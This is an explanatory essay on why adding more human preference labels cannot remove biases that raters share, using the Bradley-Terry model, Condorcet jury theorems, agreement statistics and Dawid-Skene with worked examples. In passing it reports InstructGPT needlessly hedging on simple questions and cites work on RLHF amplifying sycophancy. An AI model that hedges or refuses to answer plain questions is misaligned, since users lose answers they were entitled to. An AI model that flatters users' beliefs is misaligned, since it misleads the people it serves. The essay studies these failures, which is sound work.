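# Why more preference data cannot average away shared rater biases in reward models

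## How do human comparisons become a reward model, and what counts as a rater bias?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method standard in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous soon afterwards. It is now one of several training stages. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes it alongside instruction fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check tests whether,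 say, the solution to a mathematics problem is right. Preference training covers much of what such checks cannot assess, and its results there depend heavily on the people who compare the answers.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator. One answer explains in two sentences that the starch in bread recrystallises faster at cool temperatures. Another gives the same explanation in four paragraphs, with headings and advice on freezing loaves. A rater, either a person or a model used in place of one, judges which answer is better and picks the long one. The record of that choice is a preference label.

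A preference label holds very little information. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes interfaces that ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, and notes that developers often reduce the rating to a choice between the two answers before training. The rater also only judges which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such labels for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, which makes labels cheap. But pairs from one ranking are so closely correlated that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were separate observations. To save money, the team had only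 one contractor judge most comparisons, so there were usually no multiple judgments of a pair to average. The averaging happened inside the reward model, which fits one scoring rule to many people's choices on thousands of different prompts.

A reward model is a model that learns from preference labels to give each answer a numerical score. Engineers usually build one from a language model, replacing the last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one answer equal the difference between the two answers' scores. In symbols, with r for the score:

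$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the long answer about bread scores 2.5 and the short one 1.5, the difference is 1, the odds are *e* to 1 (about 2.7 to 1), and the formula gives the long answer a 73% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Conversely, if 73 raters in 100 choose the long answer, the scores that fit their choices are about one point apart. The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. It treats 100 raters who each have a 73% chance of choosing the long answer the same as a group where 73 firmly want the long answer and 27 firmly want the short one.

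Training adjusts the reward model's parameters in small steps, repeated over the whole dataset, to reduce a total penalty. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31; if it scores it one point lower, the penalty is 1.31. Truth and usefulness affect the total only through their influence on what raters chose.

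The policy is the language model that developers train or steer towards high scores. During training it receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process can drift towards answers unlike any that raters have seen, for which the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the policy maximises

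$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The term KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the cost of moving. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write out the ideal solution. In the notation used here, it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by *e* to the power r/β and then rescales, so that the probabilities again sum to one. A small β thus means high optimisation pressure, the term for how strongly training or selection pushes answers towards high reward-model scores.

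Best-of-n selection applies the same pressure without changing the policy's parameters. A program draws n answers from the policy, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. When n is 1, the reward model has no influence, and as n grows, the selected answer tends to score higher.

### Noise and bias

A bathroom scale can be wrong in two ways. Quartz's *Bias isn't the only problem with decision making at your company*, an interview about the book *Noise*, describes a scale that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it. If the readings scatter evenly around the right weight, their average comes close to it. But if the scale is set two kilograms too heavy, averaging a thousand readings gives a steady figure that is still two kilograms too high.

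The official vocabulary of measurement, maintained by the international committee JCGM, makes the same distinction. It defines systematic error as the part of an error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. Random error varies unpredictably, and its average over many repetitions is generally taken to be zero. The vocabulary defines measurement bias as an estimate of the systematic error. Random error is defined relative to the average of infinitely many repetitions, while systematic error is defined relative to a true value, a trustworthy standard or a value fixed by convention. The owner of a scale can therefore detect noise by stepping on it again, but needs a known weight to find out that it reads heavy.

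Independent noise consists of errors that differ at random from one rater to the next, such as a slip of the mouse or a skipped paragraph, and that cancel in an average. Shared rater bias is an error that moves most raters' judgements in the same direction and correlates with some feature of the answer. One rater's fondness for bullet points is a systematic error in that person's labels, but it behaves like noise across the pool if the next rater dislikes bullet points just as much. A shared bias can favour different opinions on different prompts. If raters reward agreement with the user, as Shapira and colleagues suppose in their analysis, they will favour opposite answers for users with opposite beliefs, but anyone who knows a user's belief can predict which answer they will favour.

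Random noise and bias are not always easy to separate in real labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a model's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Those scores look like pure noise. But in a second dataset, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who marks nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The comparison also has no known correct scores, so it can't show which group is more accurate.

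### What the judgements are supposed to measure

Rater bias has to be measured against a target, some account of what raters' judgements ought to match. People who write about rater bias use at least three different targets, and often do not say which one they mean.

The simplest standard is what raters say now, in the time the job allows. On this view, a pool of raters may misrepresent the wider public, but it cannot be mistaken about its own preferences, and the long answer about bread is better because people chose it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) defends this position, arguing that a random, representative group of raters, given the role with the developer's consent, can act as a "mini-legislature" whose choices give the developer reasons to comply whether or not they track an independent standard. But raters' present choices may not reflect settled preferences.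 In data from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater scored the same neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Perhaps the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

A more demanding target is what the same people would say after checking, with enough time and the relevant expertise. Someone who picks a confident answer about a drug dose will normally take the choice back on learning that the dose is wrong, and it seems odd to train a model on a choice the rater has withdrawn. Developers cannot observe this considered judgement directly and can only approximate it, by paying specialists or by giving raters sources and time. Some people would still disagree after reflection. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates mistaken labels from cases with no single correct preference, and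 gives the example of a cautious answer that suits a safety-critical question but annoys people in casual conversation.

The third candidate is an external fact, such as whether a calculation is correct or a program passes its tests. Judgments based on such facts are the clearest, but they cover only part of what people want from an answer. For example, two explanations of why bread goes stale can be equally true while one is much easier to follow.

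Developers have made different choices here, but Coyne finds that they seldom state them. Ouyang and colleagues are an exception. They write that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened contractors partly for agreement with those researchers. Coyne calls this extension, because raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The target may then be any of the three, depending on what the designers care about. In early work at Anthropic, the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as treating raters as independent sources of evidence. Many instructions don't specify whose standards to apply. A rater who must decide whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could report company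 policy, a personal view or the standards of the community, and Coyne suspects that this confusion explains some of the disagreement between raters. Coyne proposes splitting the task so that each dimension has its own raters and standard. For instance, specialists might judge accuracy and a representative sample might judge offensiveness.

InstructGPT also shows that developers do not treat raters' choices as the final standard for good behavior. The trained model sometimes hedged on simple questions, claiming that no one could predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward model learned to do the same. The researchers listed the hedging among the model's mistakes, although it would have counted as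 a success if the target had been to match raters' choices.

### When a liking for longer answers is an error

These targets differ most visibly on length. There are good reasons to treat a preference for longer answers as legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a paper about removing length bias, acknowledges in its limitations section that human preference may not be independent of length. Thorough explanations with evidence tend to be longer than vague ones, and users sometimes ask for detail. Making scores wholly independent of length would then remove something people want. The *compar:IA* (2026) project, a French government website where people compare the answers of two models, warns that longer and more confident answers may win even when their information is no better, and that this effect is hard to separate from genuine preference.

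When the target is different, the same liking for long answers can be a fault. The labelling instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations counted "overly long or rambling answers" against helpfulness, so a rater who rewarded padding departed from the designers' standard. In medicine the standard is patient safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined comparisons of answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were systematically longer, while preference scores were negatively associated with scores on the safety-critical parts of the grading scheme. These associations do not prove that length itself won the comparisons or made answers less safe, but they do show that the preferred answer cannot be assumed to give safe clinical advice.

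The definition in *One Bias After Another* (2026) leaves room for both views. Length may affect the score, but it should make no difference when correctness is held fixed, so that wordiness alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. Grade-school mathematics suits this test because a correct solution can be very short or run to several hundred words. The same test works for the bread question, with usefulness in place of correctness. The advice on freezing is extra content, and a reader who wants it has a sound reason to choose the longer answer. But if a rater would still choose the longer answer with repetition in place of that advice, and would regret the choice on a careful reading, then length is a spurious attribute, meaning a feature that affects an answer's score without making the answer better in the intended sense.

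The central claim applies once someone has fixed that intended sense. When most raters are biased in the same direction relative to the target, collecting more labels from the same kind of raters measures the bias more precisely but does not remove it. Removing it requires information from outside those labels, such as a small set of answers checked against the target or well-founded knowledge of how the raters err.

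## What does averaging many judgements remove, and what does it leave?

Suppose a developer draws one long answer at random from a dataset and asks n raters to score it from 0 to 100. Let θ be the score it deserves by whatever target the developer has fixed. Rater i gives the score

$$x_i = \theta + b + e_i$$

The constant b is the shared bias, the average number of points by which raters overrate long answers. The term e_i is the rest of rater i's error. It averages zero over many long answers, has variance σ², and has correlation ρ with any other rater's term. A positive ρ means that when one rater overrates an answer by more than usual, the others tend to do so too.

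Averaging the n scores leaves b unchanged, because every score contains it. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n². Adding the square of the bias gives the expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{x}-\theta)^2\big] = b^2 + \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

Only the last term contains n. With a bias of 5 points, a standard deviation σ of 20 points and a correlation of 0.3, the expected squared error of a single rater is 25 + 120 + 280 = 425, a typical error of about 21 points. The typical error is 13 points with ten raters and 12 with a thousand, so the last 990 raters reduce it by only about one point. If the errors were uncorrelated, a thousand raters would leave a typical error of 5 points, which is the bias.

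The middle term, ρσ², is the covariance between two raters' errors. In *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, Peleg and Zamir (2010) derive the same lower limit for yes-or-no votes by interchangeable voters. As the group grows, the variance of the average vote approaches the covariance between any two votes.

### The effective number of raters

The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance. Independent raters would give a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above yields

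$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

When the correlation between raters' errors, ρ, is 0.3, three raters count as 1.9 independent raters, ten as 2.7 and a hundred as just under 3.3. Adding more raters can't raise this above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. When the correlation is 0.05, ten raters count as nearly seven, and the limit is 20.

This formula does not include the bias b. A thousand raters with uncorrelated errors and a shared bias of 5 points have an effective number of a thousand, but their average is still 5 points too high. A high effective number therefore shows that an average is stable, but not that it is correct.

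### More raters or more items

Each term of the squared error corresponds to a different kind of mistake. The last term is independent noise, which extra raters remove.

The middle term comes from mistakes that raters share on one item but that follow no pattern across items. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and most raters believe it is Sydney, they will mark down the answer that gives Canberra, and hiring more raters with the same belief will not help. But the mistake is unrelated to the answer's length or tone. Over thousands of questions, such mistakes will sometimes favour the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one, so they cancel in any estimate of how good long answers are, even though the judgement on the Australia question stays wrong.

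Averaging does not remove the bias b, because b is tied to a feature of the answers. If raters overrate long answers, they will overrate the next thousand long answers too. An error that raises every score equally cancels when two answers are compared, so a bias affects a comparison only if it favours one of them.

| Kind of error | Example | More raters per item | More items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | A skipped paragraph | Shrinks | Shrinks |
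| Shared on one item, unrelated to any feature across items | A misconception about one fact | Remains | Shrinks |
| Shared and tied to a feature | A liking for length | Remains | Remains |

A small extension of the formula shows how much each purchase is worth. If n raters score each of m long answers, and the shared mistakes on different answers are unrelated, the squared error of the overall average is

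$$b^2 + \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{mn}$$

With the same numbers as before, having ten raters judge each of 1,000 answers gives a mean squared error of 25.15. Having one rater judge each of 10,000 answers uses the same number of labels and gives 25.04. For learning about answers in general, spreading labels over more answers is therefore slightly better than collecting several per answer, which supports OpenAI's decision to have one contractor judge most InstructGPT comparisons. In both cases, the squared bias contributes 25 points, almost all of the remaining error. A reward model fits differences between scores rather than averages, but the bias affects those scores in much the same way.

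A rater's personal habits carry over from item to item, which violates another of the formula's assumptions. If 40 contractors label a whole dataset and a quirk happens to be common among them, having them label more items will not remove it. Recruiting more contractors will remove it if the quirk is rarer in the population they come from.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Preference labels record choices, and the best-known argument for pooling choices is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters, to avoid ties, who decide by majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem assumes that whether one voter is correct is independent of whether the others are, and that every voter has the same probability p of being correct, with p above one half. The probability of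 a correct majority then rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. If p is 0.6, the majority is correct 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and about 98% with 101.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Start with an odd number of voters, n = 2m + 1, and add two more. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing vote was decided by a single vote. If the correct side was one vote behind, two correct newcomers rescue it, and if it was one vote ahead, two mistaken newcomers defeat it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in the majority's accuracy:

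$$\binom{n}{m}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Everything in this expression is positive except, possibly, the last factor. If p is above one half, every additional pair of voters helps.

The theorem also needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on who votes or how, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. How far a developer can rely on the theorem therefore depends on what counts as correct. If the correct answer is the one that most people in the rater population would choose, a randomly drawn rater is right more than half the time by definition, and a large enough sample will almost certainly find that answer. If correctness is instead set by considered judgement or an external fact, the probability p that a rater is right can be anything, and the developer needs evidence that it exceeds one half.

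### When most raters choose the worse answer

If p is below one half, the factor 2p − 1 is negative, and every additional pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be correct. Suppose a long answer contains an error, a short one is correct, and 60% of raters prefer the long one. A single rater labels the pair correctly 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time, so a developer who collects many more votes to clean up the label will almost certainly end up with the wrong one.

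A bias can do this even if few raters share it. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) describes the "miracle of aggregation", in which most voters do no better than a coin toss but a small group knows the answer. The random votes roughly cancel, and the informed few decide the result. A biased few can decide it in the same way. Suppose a short answer is slightly better than a long one, but nine in ten raters can't tell and guess, while the tenth always picks the longer answer. A randomly chosen rater then has a 55% chance of picking the long answer, which wins about 84% of majority votes among 101 raters and more than 99.9% among 1,001. A weak bias therefore has the most influence on a large majority vote when the comparison is close.

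Romaniega Sancho also asks how often the theorem's conclusion holds when nothing is known about the voters. If each voter's accuracy is drawn separately from a distribution centred on one half, the conclusion holds with probability zero. If the distribution is tilted towards incompetence, the majority can be almost surely wrong. The first result depends on drawing each accuracy separately. If all voters had the same accuracy, the probability would be the chance that this accuracy exceeds one half. That case may be closer to raters with the same training and instructions. On either assumption, confidence in a large majority has to come from evidence about its members' accuracy, not from their number.

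### Why accuracy can stop short of certainty

Raters usually work alone, but their errors may still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to assume otherwise. Secret voting stops voters from influencing each other, but they may still have read the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same hot room. Any such common cause makes their errors correlated. Preference raters read the same two answers and often follow the same written guidelines. Panels of AI judges have a similar problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) notes that AI models are rarely independent in practice.

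Condorcet's theorem still holds if votes are independent given their common causes and each voter is more likely to be right than wrong whatever those causes are. But these conditions are hard to meet together. Describing an item in enough detail to capture everything that influences all raters makes independence plausible, but it also separates out the misleading items, on which most raters are wrong. With a looser description, the raters' average accuracy is above one half again, but their errors are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the point to a 2008 paper by Franz Dietrich, calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

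Suppose raters vote independently on each item. They are right with probability 0.7 on 80% of items and with probability 0.4 on the other 20%, where the worse answer is longer and more confident. A single rater is right on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64% of items. With unlimited raters, the majority vote is right on every item in the first group and wrong on every item in the second, so its accuracy is 80%.

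A majority vote of three raters gets 70% of items right, and a vote of eleven gets 79%. Accuracy peaks at about 82% with 31 raters, then declines toward 80%. At the peak, the majority is right on 99% of the easier items, so more votes can add little there. It is still right 13% of the time on the misleading items, and more votes eliminate those lucky successes. A developer who added raters and tracked overall accuracy would see a large improvement followed by a small loss, even though accuracy on the misleading items had been falling from the start.

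In 2013, Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the jury theorem for votes with common causes. They assume that votes are independent given those causes, and that each rater accuracy above one half is at least as common as the accuracy equally far below it. For instance, 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4. Larger groups are then more reliable, but the majority's accuracy approaches a limit below 1 unless raters do better than chance under all circumstances. The limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. The 80% example has the limit this rule gives. However, the majority's accuracy can fall as the group grows because the example breaks the second assumption, with an accuracy of 0.4 on a fifth of items and 0.6 on none.

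Peleg and Zamir (2012) establish exactly when the probability that a majority of interchangeable voters is right approaches one as voters are added. Voters are interchangeable if swapping any of them leaves all the probabilities the same. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence of such voters behaves as if chance first picked one accuracy for everybody and each person then voted independently with that accuracy. The majority approaches certainty if and only if this shared accuracy is above one half with probability one. An average above one half is not enough. A fixed share of misleading items in the data therefore limits how accurate the majority can be, however accurate the raters are on the other items.

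Shared sources can also create this ceiling. Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) recounts a 2004 result by Dietrich and Christian List: when all voters draw on a small set of unreliable sources, even a very large population can be no more reliable than those sources. If raters all check a medical answer against the same outdated web page, each additional rater adds another reading of that page rather than independent evidence.

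### Which kinds of correlation do harm

Not all correlation is so damaging. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that majorities still approach certainty if the average correlation between votes is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate the lower bound behind this result. If p̄ is the voters' average accuracy, above one half, and V is the variance of the fraction of votes that are correct, then

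$$P(\text{majority correct}) \ge \frac{(\bar{p}-\tfrac12)^2}{V+(\bar{p}-\tfrac12)^2}$$

With independent votes, V shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and the bound approaches 100%. If the votes share a lasting common influence, V stops shrinking before it reaches zero. In the 80% example, V settles at 0.0144 and the bound at 58%, which is correct but well below the true figure.

Ladha's bound is most useful for very large groups. Condorcet also concluded that a larger committee is more reliable than a smaller one. In 2007, Daniel Berend and Luba Sapir found general conditions under which this holds for finite committees with correlated voters. Pivato extends the large-group result to decisions with more than two options and to many other voting rules. He shows that a suitable rule converges on the correct answer as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population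 grows. This condition allows voters to influence each other strongly within small circles, provided the circles are not too densely connected.

Suppose 100 raters work in 20 teams of five, with error correlations of 0.3 within each team and zero between teams. They count as about 45 independent raters, and adding teams raises that number without limit. If errors correlate at 0.3 between every pair of raters, the 100 count as only about 3.3. An ambiguity in the guidelines, which affects every rater, is therefore a much bigger problem than one team leader's odd reading of them. The pattern of contact between raters also matters. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) simulated voters who copy or oppose their neighbours. Networks dominated by a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks where influence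 stayed local.

Negative correlation is better still, because one rater's mistake then tends to coincide with another's correct choice. At a correlation of −0.05, ten raters count as about 18 independent ones. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in an earlier discussion paper, *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, prove that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if the covariances between voters add up to zero or less and average accuracy does not fall towards one half too quickly. But a large pool can have only a slight negative correlation on average. Because a variance cannot be negative, the average correlation among n raters cannot be lower than −1/(n−1), which is about −0.001 for a thousand raters. Arrhenius and Markström describe a group exactly at this limit, in which the correct side always wins by the smallest possible margin, but which voters are correct varies at random.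 In a large group of this kind, each voter is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

Positive average correlation between votes does not by itself prevent a majority from being right. Peleg and Zamir prove this by mixing voters who are always right into a correlated group, so that those voters form a majority at every group size. No developer has such a pool of raters.

Correlations between pairs of voters therefore do not determine how accurate a majority will be, a point that Braha and de Aguiar trace to work by Serguei Kaniovski in 2010. In the 80% example, the correlation between two raters' successes is only 0.0625, so an unlimited pool has an effective number of 16. Fifteen independent raters with the same individual accuracy of 64% would produce a correct majority 87% of the time, which the actual pool never reaches at any size. A second pool could have an accuracy of 0.76 on half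 the items and 0.52 on the other half. Its average accuracy would also be 64%, and the correlation between two raters would also be 0.0625. But its majority would be right on about 95% of items with 1,001 raters and approach 100% as the pool grew, because its raters are right more often than not on both halves.

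## Why does high agreement between raters not reveal a bias they share?

A developer needs the correct labels to compute raters' accuracy or the correlation between their errors, but measuring agreement requires only two or more judgements of the same item. Annotation teams consistently treat agreement as their main measure of quality, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026).

High agreement is evidence that raters reproduce one another's labels (reliability), but it does not show that the labels measure the right thing (validity). *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, gives the example of observers who count pupils as engaged only when they raise their hands. The observers can agree almost perfectly and still miss every pupil who is quietly paying attention. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for language models, warns that annotators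 may all agree on a judgement and all be mistaken.

### What agreement statistics correct for

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It makes no correction for luck, although two raters who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes several statistics that do. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e that would arise if both raters assigned labels at random, each with their usual frequencies:

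$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On a rating scale, it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and is more stable when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each mark 95 of 100 answers as safe and five as harmful, but never mark the same answer as harmful. They agree on 90 answers. Kappa is −0.05, because it estimates chance agreement at 90.5%, while AC1 is 0.89. Neither figure depends on how many of the ten disputed answers are harmful.

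### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose there are two worlds in which raters compare answers A and B, shown in random order. In the quality world, each rater picks the better answer 90% of the time. In the length world, each rater picks the longer answer 90% of the time, and length is unrelated to quality. In both worlds, raters deviate from these patterns independently of one another.

In the quality world, when A is better, two raters both choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both choose B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. When B is better, these probabilities swap. A is better half the time, so both raters choose A on 41% of pairs, both choose B on 41%, and they disagree on 18%. The arithmetic is the same in the length world, with "longer" in place of "better".

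| | Quality world | Length world |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 41% | 41% |
| Both choose B | 41% | 41% |
| Rater 1 chooses A, rater 2 chooses B | 9% | 9% |
| Rater 1 chooses B, rater 2 chooses A | 9% | 9% |
| Percentage agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy of each rater | 90% | 50% |

Each rater chooses A half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64. On a large dataset, alpha and AC1 are 0.64 too.

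More raters do not help. With n raters, the probability that a particular k of them choose A and the rest choose B is, in both worlds,

$$\tfrac12\left(0.9^{k}\,0.1^{\,n-k} + 0.1^{k}\,0.9^{\,n-k}\right)$$

Any given table of labels is therefore equally likely in both worlds, so no statistic computed from the labels alone can distinguish them. Five raters would be unanimous on 59% of pairs in either world, but their unanimous verdicts would almost always be right in the quality world and right only half the time in the length world.

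Raters who chose the worse answer 90% of the time would also produce this table. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states more generally that swapping the two true labels and exchanging the raters' error rates to match leaves the distribution of observed labels unchanged. An analyst therefore has to assume from the start that some rater does better than chance.

If raters pick the longer answer 90% of the time because they favor length, their labels will correlate strongly with length, which should make a developer suspicious. But the same correlation would appear if raters picked the better answer 90% of the time and the longer answer always happened to be better. To tell these explanations apart, the developer needs evidence of quality other than the raters' choices.

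### Reliable panels that disagree with experts

Real raters can agree with one another while their ratings barely correlate with those of experts. SummEval is a dataset of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems, that three experts and five crowdworkers rated on four qualities such as coherence and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reports that one crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, and that the crowd's average rating had an estimated reliability of about 0.83. Yet that average correlated at only 0.006 to 0.072 with the experts' average. In the experts' first round, before they saw one another's scores, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.41 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowd, so a developer who chose the panel with the higher agreement would have chosen the crowd.

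The crowd's ratings varied systematically with the news article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, and comparing systems depends on the differences between them. Narayanan does not establish that the experts were right or why the panels diverged. A preference for longer summaries does not explain the divergence, since the crowd's ratings barely correlated with length.

Language models used as raters can also agree more with one another than with people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one another on about 82% of comparisons but with human raters on only 68% to 70.5%. A bias shared by the models could explain these rates, and so could a bias shared by the people.

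### How Dawid-Skene mistakes a shared bias for the truth

Some methods try to get more out of the labels by working out which raters to trust. The best known dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the true labels and each rater's error rates together. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse of crowdsourcing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for its two alternating steps. Simplified for a choice between two answers, it works like this:

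1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the correct labels.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, p, as the share of pairs on which that rater matches the guess.
3. Guess the labels again, this time giving each vote the weight log(p/(1 − p)), so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The full method uses probabilities in place of firm guesses and allows a rater's error rate to differ between the true labels.

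Suppose four raters pick the longer answer 90% of the time, while a fifth reads carefully and picks the better answer 95% of the time. Length is again unrelated to quality. The majority picks the longer answer on 97% of pairs. Measured against the majority's choices, each of the four looks 90% accurate, and the careful rater looks 52% accurate. In step 3, each of the four gets a weight of about 2.2, and the careful rater gets about 0.1. Over the next few rounds, the careful rater's estimated accuracy falls to 50% and their weight falls to zero.

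The method thus rates four raters as excellent and the fifth as no better than chance. In fact the four are right half the time, and the fifth, the careful rater, is right 95% of the time. Plain majority voting would at least have let the careful rater decide the 5% of pairs on which the other four split evenly. If longer answers were better on only 40% of pairs, the careful rater would pick the longer answer 41% of the time, and the method would even give that rater a negative weight, counting each vote against the answer the rater chose.

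Dawid-Skene fails here because it assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that an assumption of this kind essentially requires errors to come from pure mistakes or inattention, with no systematic bias related to the text's content. In the example, the assumption is false if the "true label" is the better answer, but it holds exactly if the "true label" is the longer one. The method therefore estimates which answer is longer, not which is better, and checking how well the model fits the labels would not reveal the error.

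Adding raters does not necessarily solve the problem. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct cases in which every judge beats chance, yet methods that assume independence still get a constant fraction of items wrong however many judges vote. Such methods treat correlated agreement on the wrong answer as strong evidence. A method that modeled the correlations correctly would approach perfect accuracy in those cases, but not in the length world, where the labels carry no information about quality.

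Results on real data are mixed. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, combined the judgments of 11 to 20 language models. On two sets of comparisons of answer quality and safety, Dawid-Skene was right about 55% of the time and majority voting about 70%. Dawid-Skene did better than majority voting on three of the four other datasets. Their own method, CARE, is designed to separate quality from influences that judges share, such as verbosity, but it still needs a way to identify which hidden factor is quality. The default is the factor behind the strongest shared variation, which in the length world would be length. When that default is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples rated by people.

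Adjusting for harsh and lenient raters has a similar limit, because it corrects only for differences between raters. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a model from educational testing to 15 raters' judgments of summaries. Three raters were consistently more lenient than the others, and correcting for such differences changed the ranking of the summarization systems. If all 15 had been equally lenient, there would have been no difference in leniency to correct.

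### Screening raters by agreement

Removing raters who often disagree with their peers can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose 70% of a large pool pick the longer answer 90% of the time, and 30% pick the better answer 90% of the time. Two raters with the same habit agree on 82% of pairs, and two with different habits agree on 50%. On average, a rater who favours length agrees with the rest of the pool 72% of the time, while a rater who judges quality agrees with it 60% of the time. A cutoff at 65% therefore removes everyone who judges quality.

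Average agreement then rises from 69% to 82%, but the accuracy of a single label falls from 62% to 50%. The share of labels that favour the longer answer rises from 78% to 90%.

The result depends on whom the raters have to agree with. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a project that used a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts. In the example above, requiring agreement with experts who judged quality would keep the right 30%, while requiring agreement with experts who shared the preference for length would remove them.

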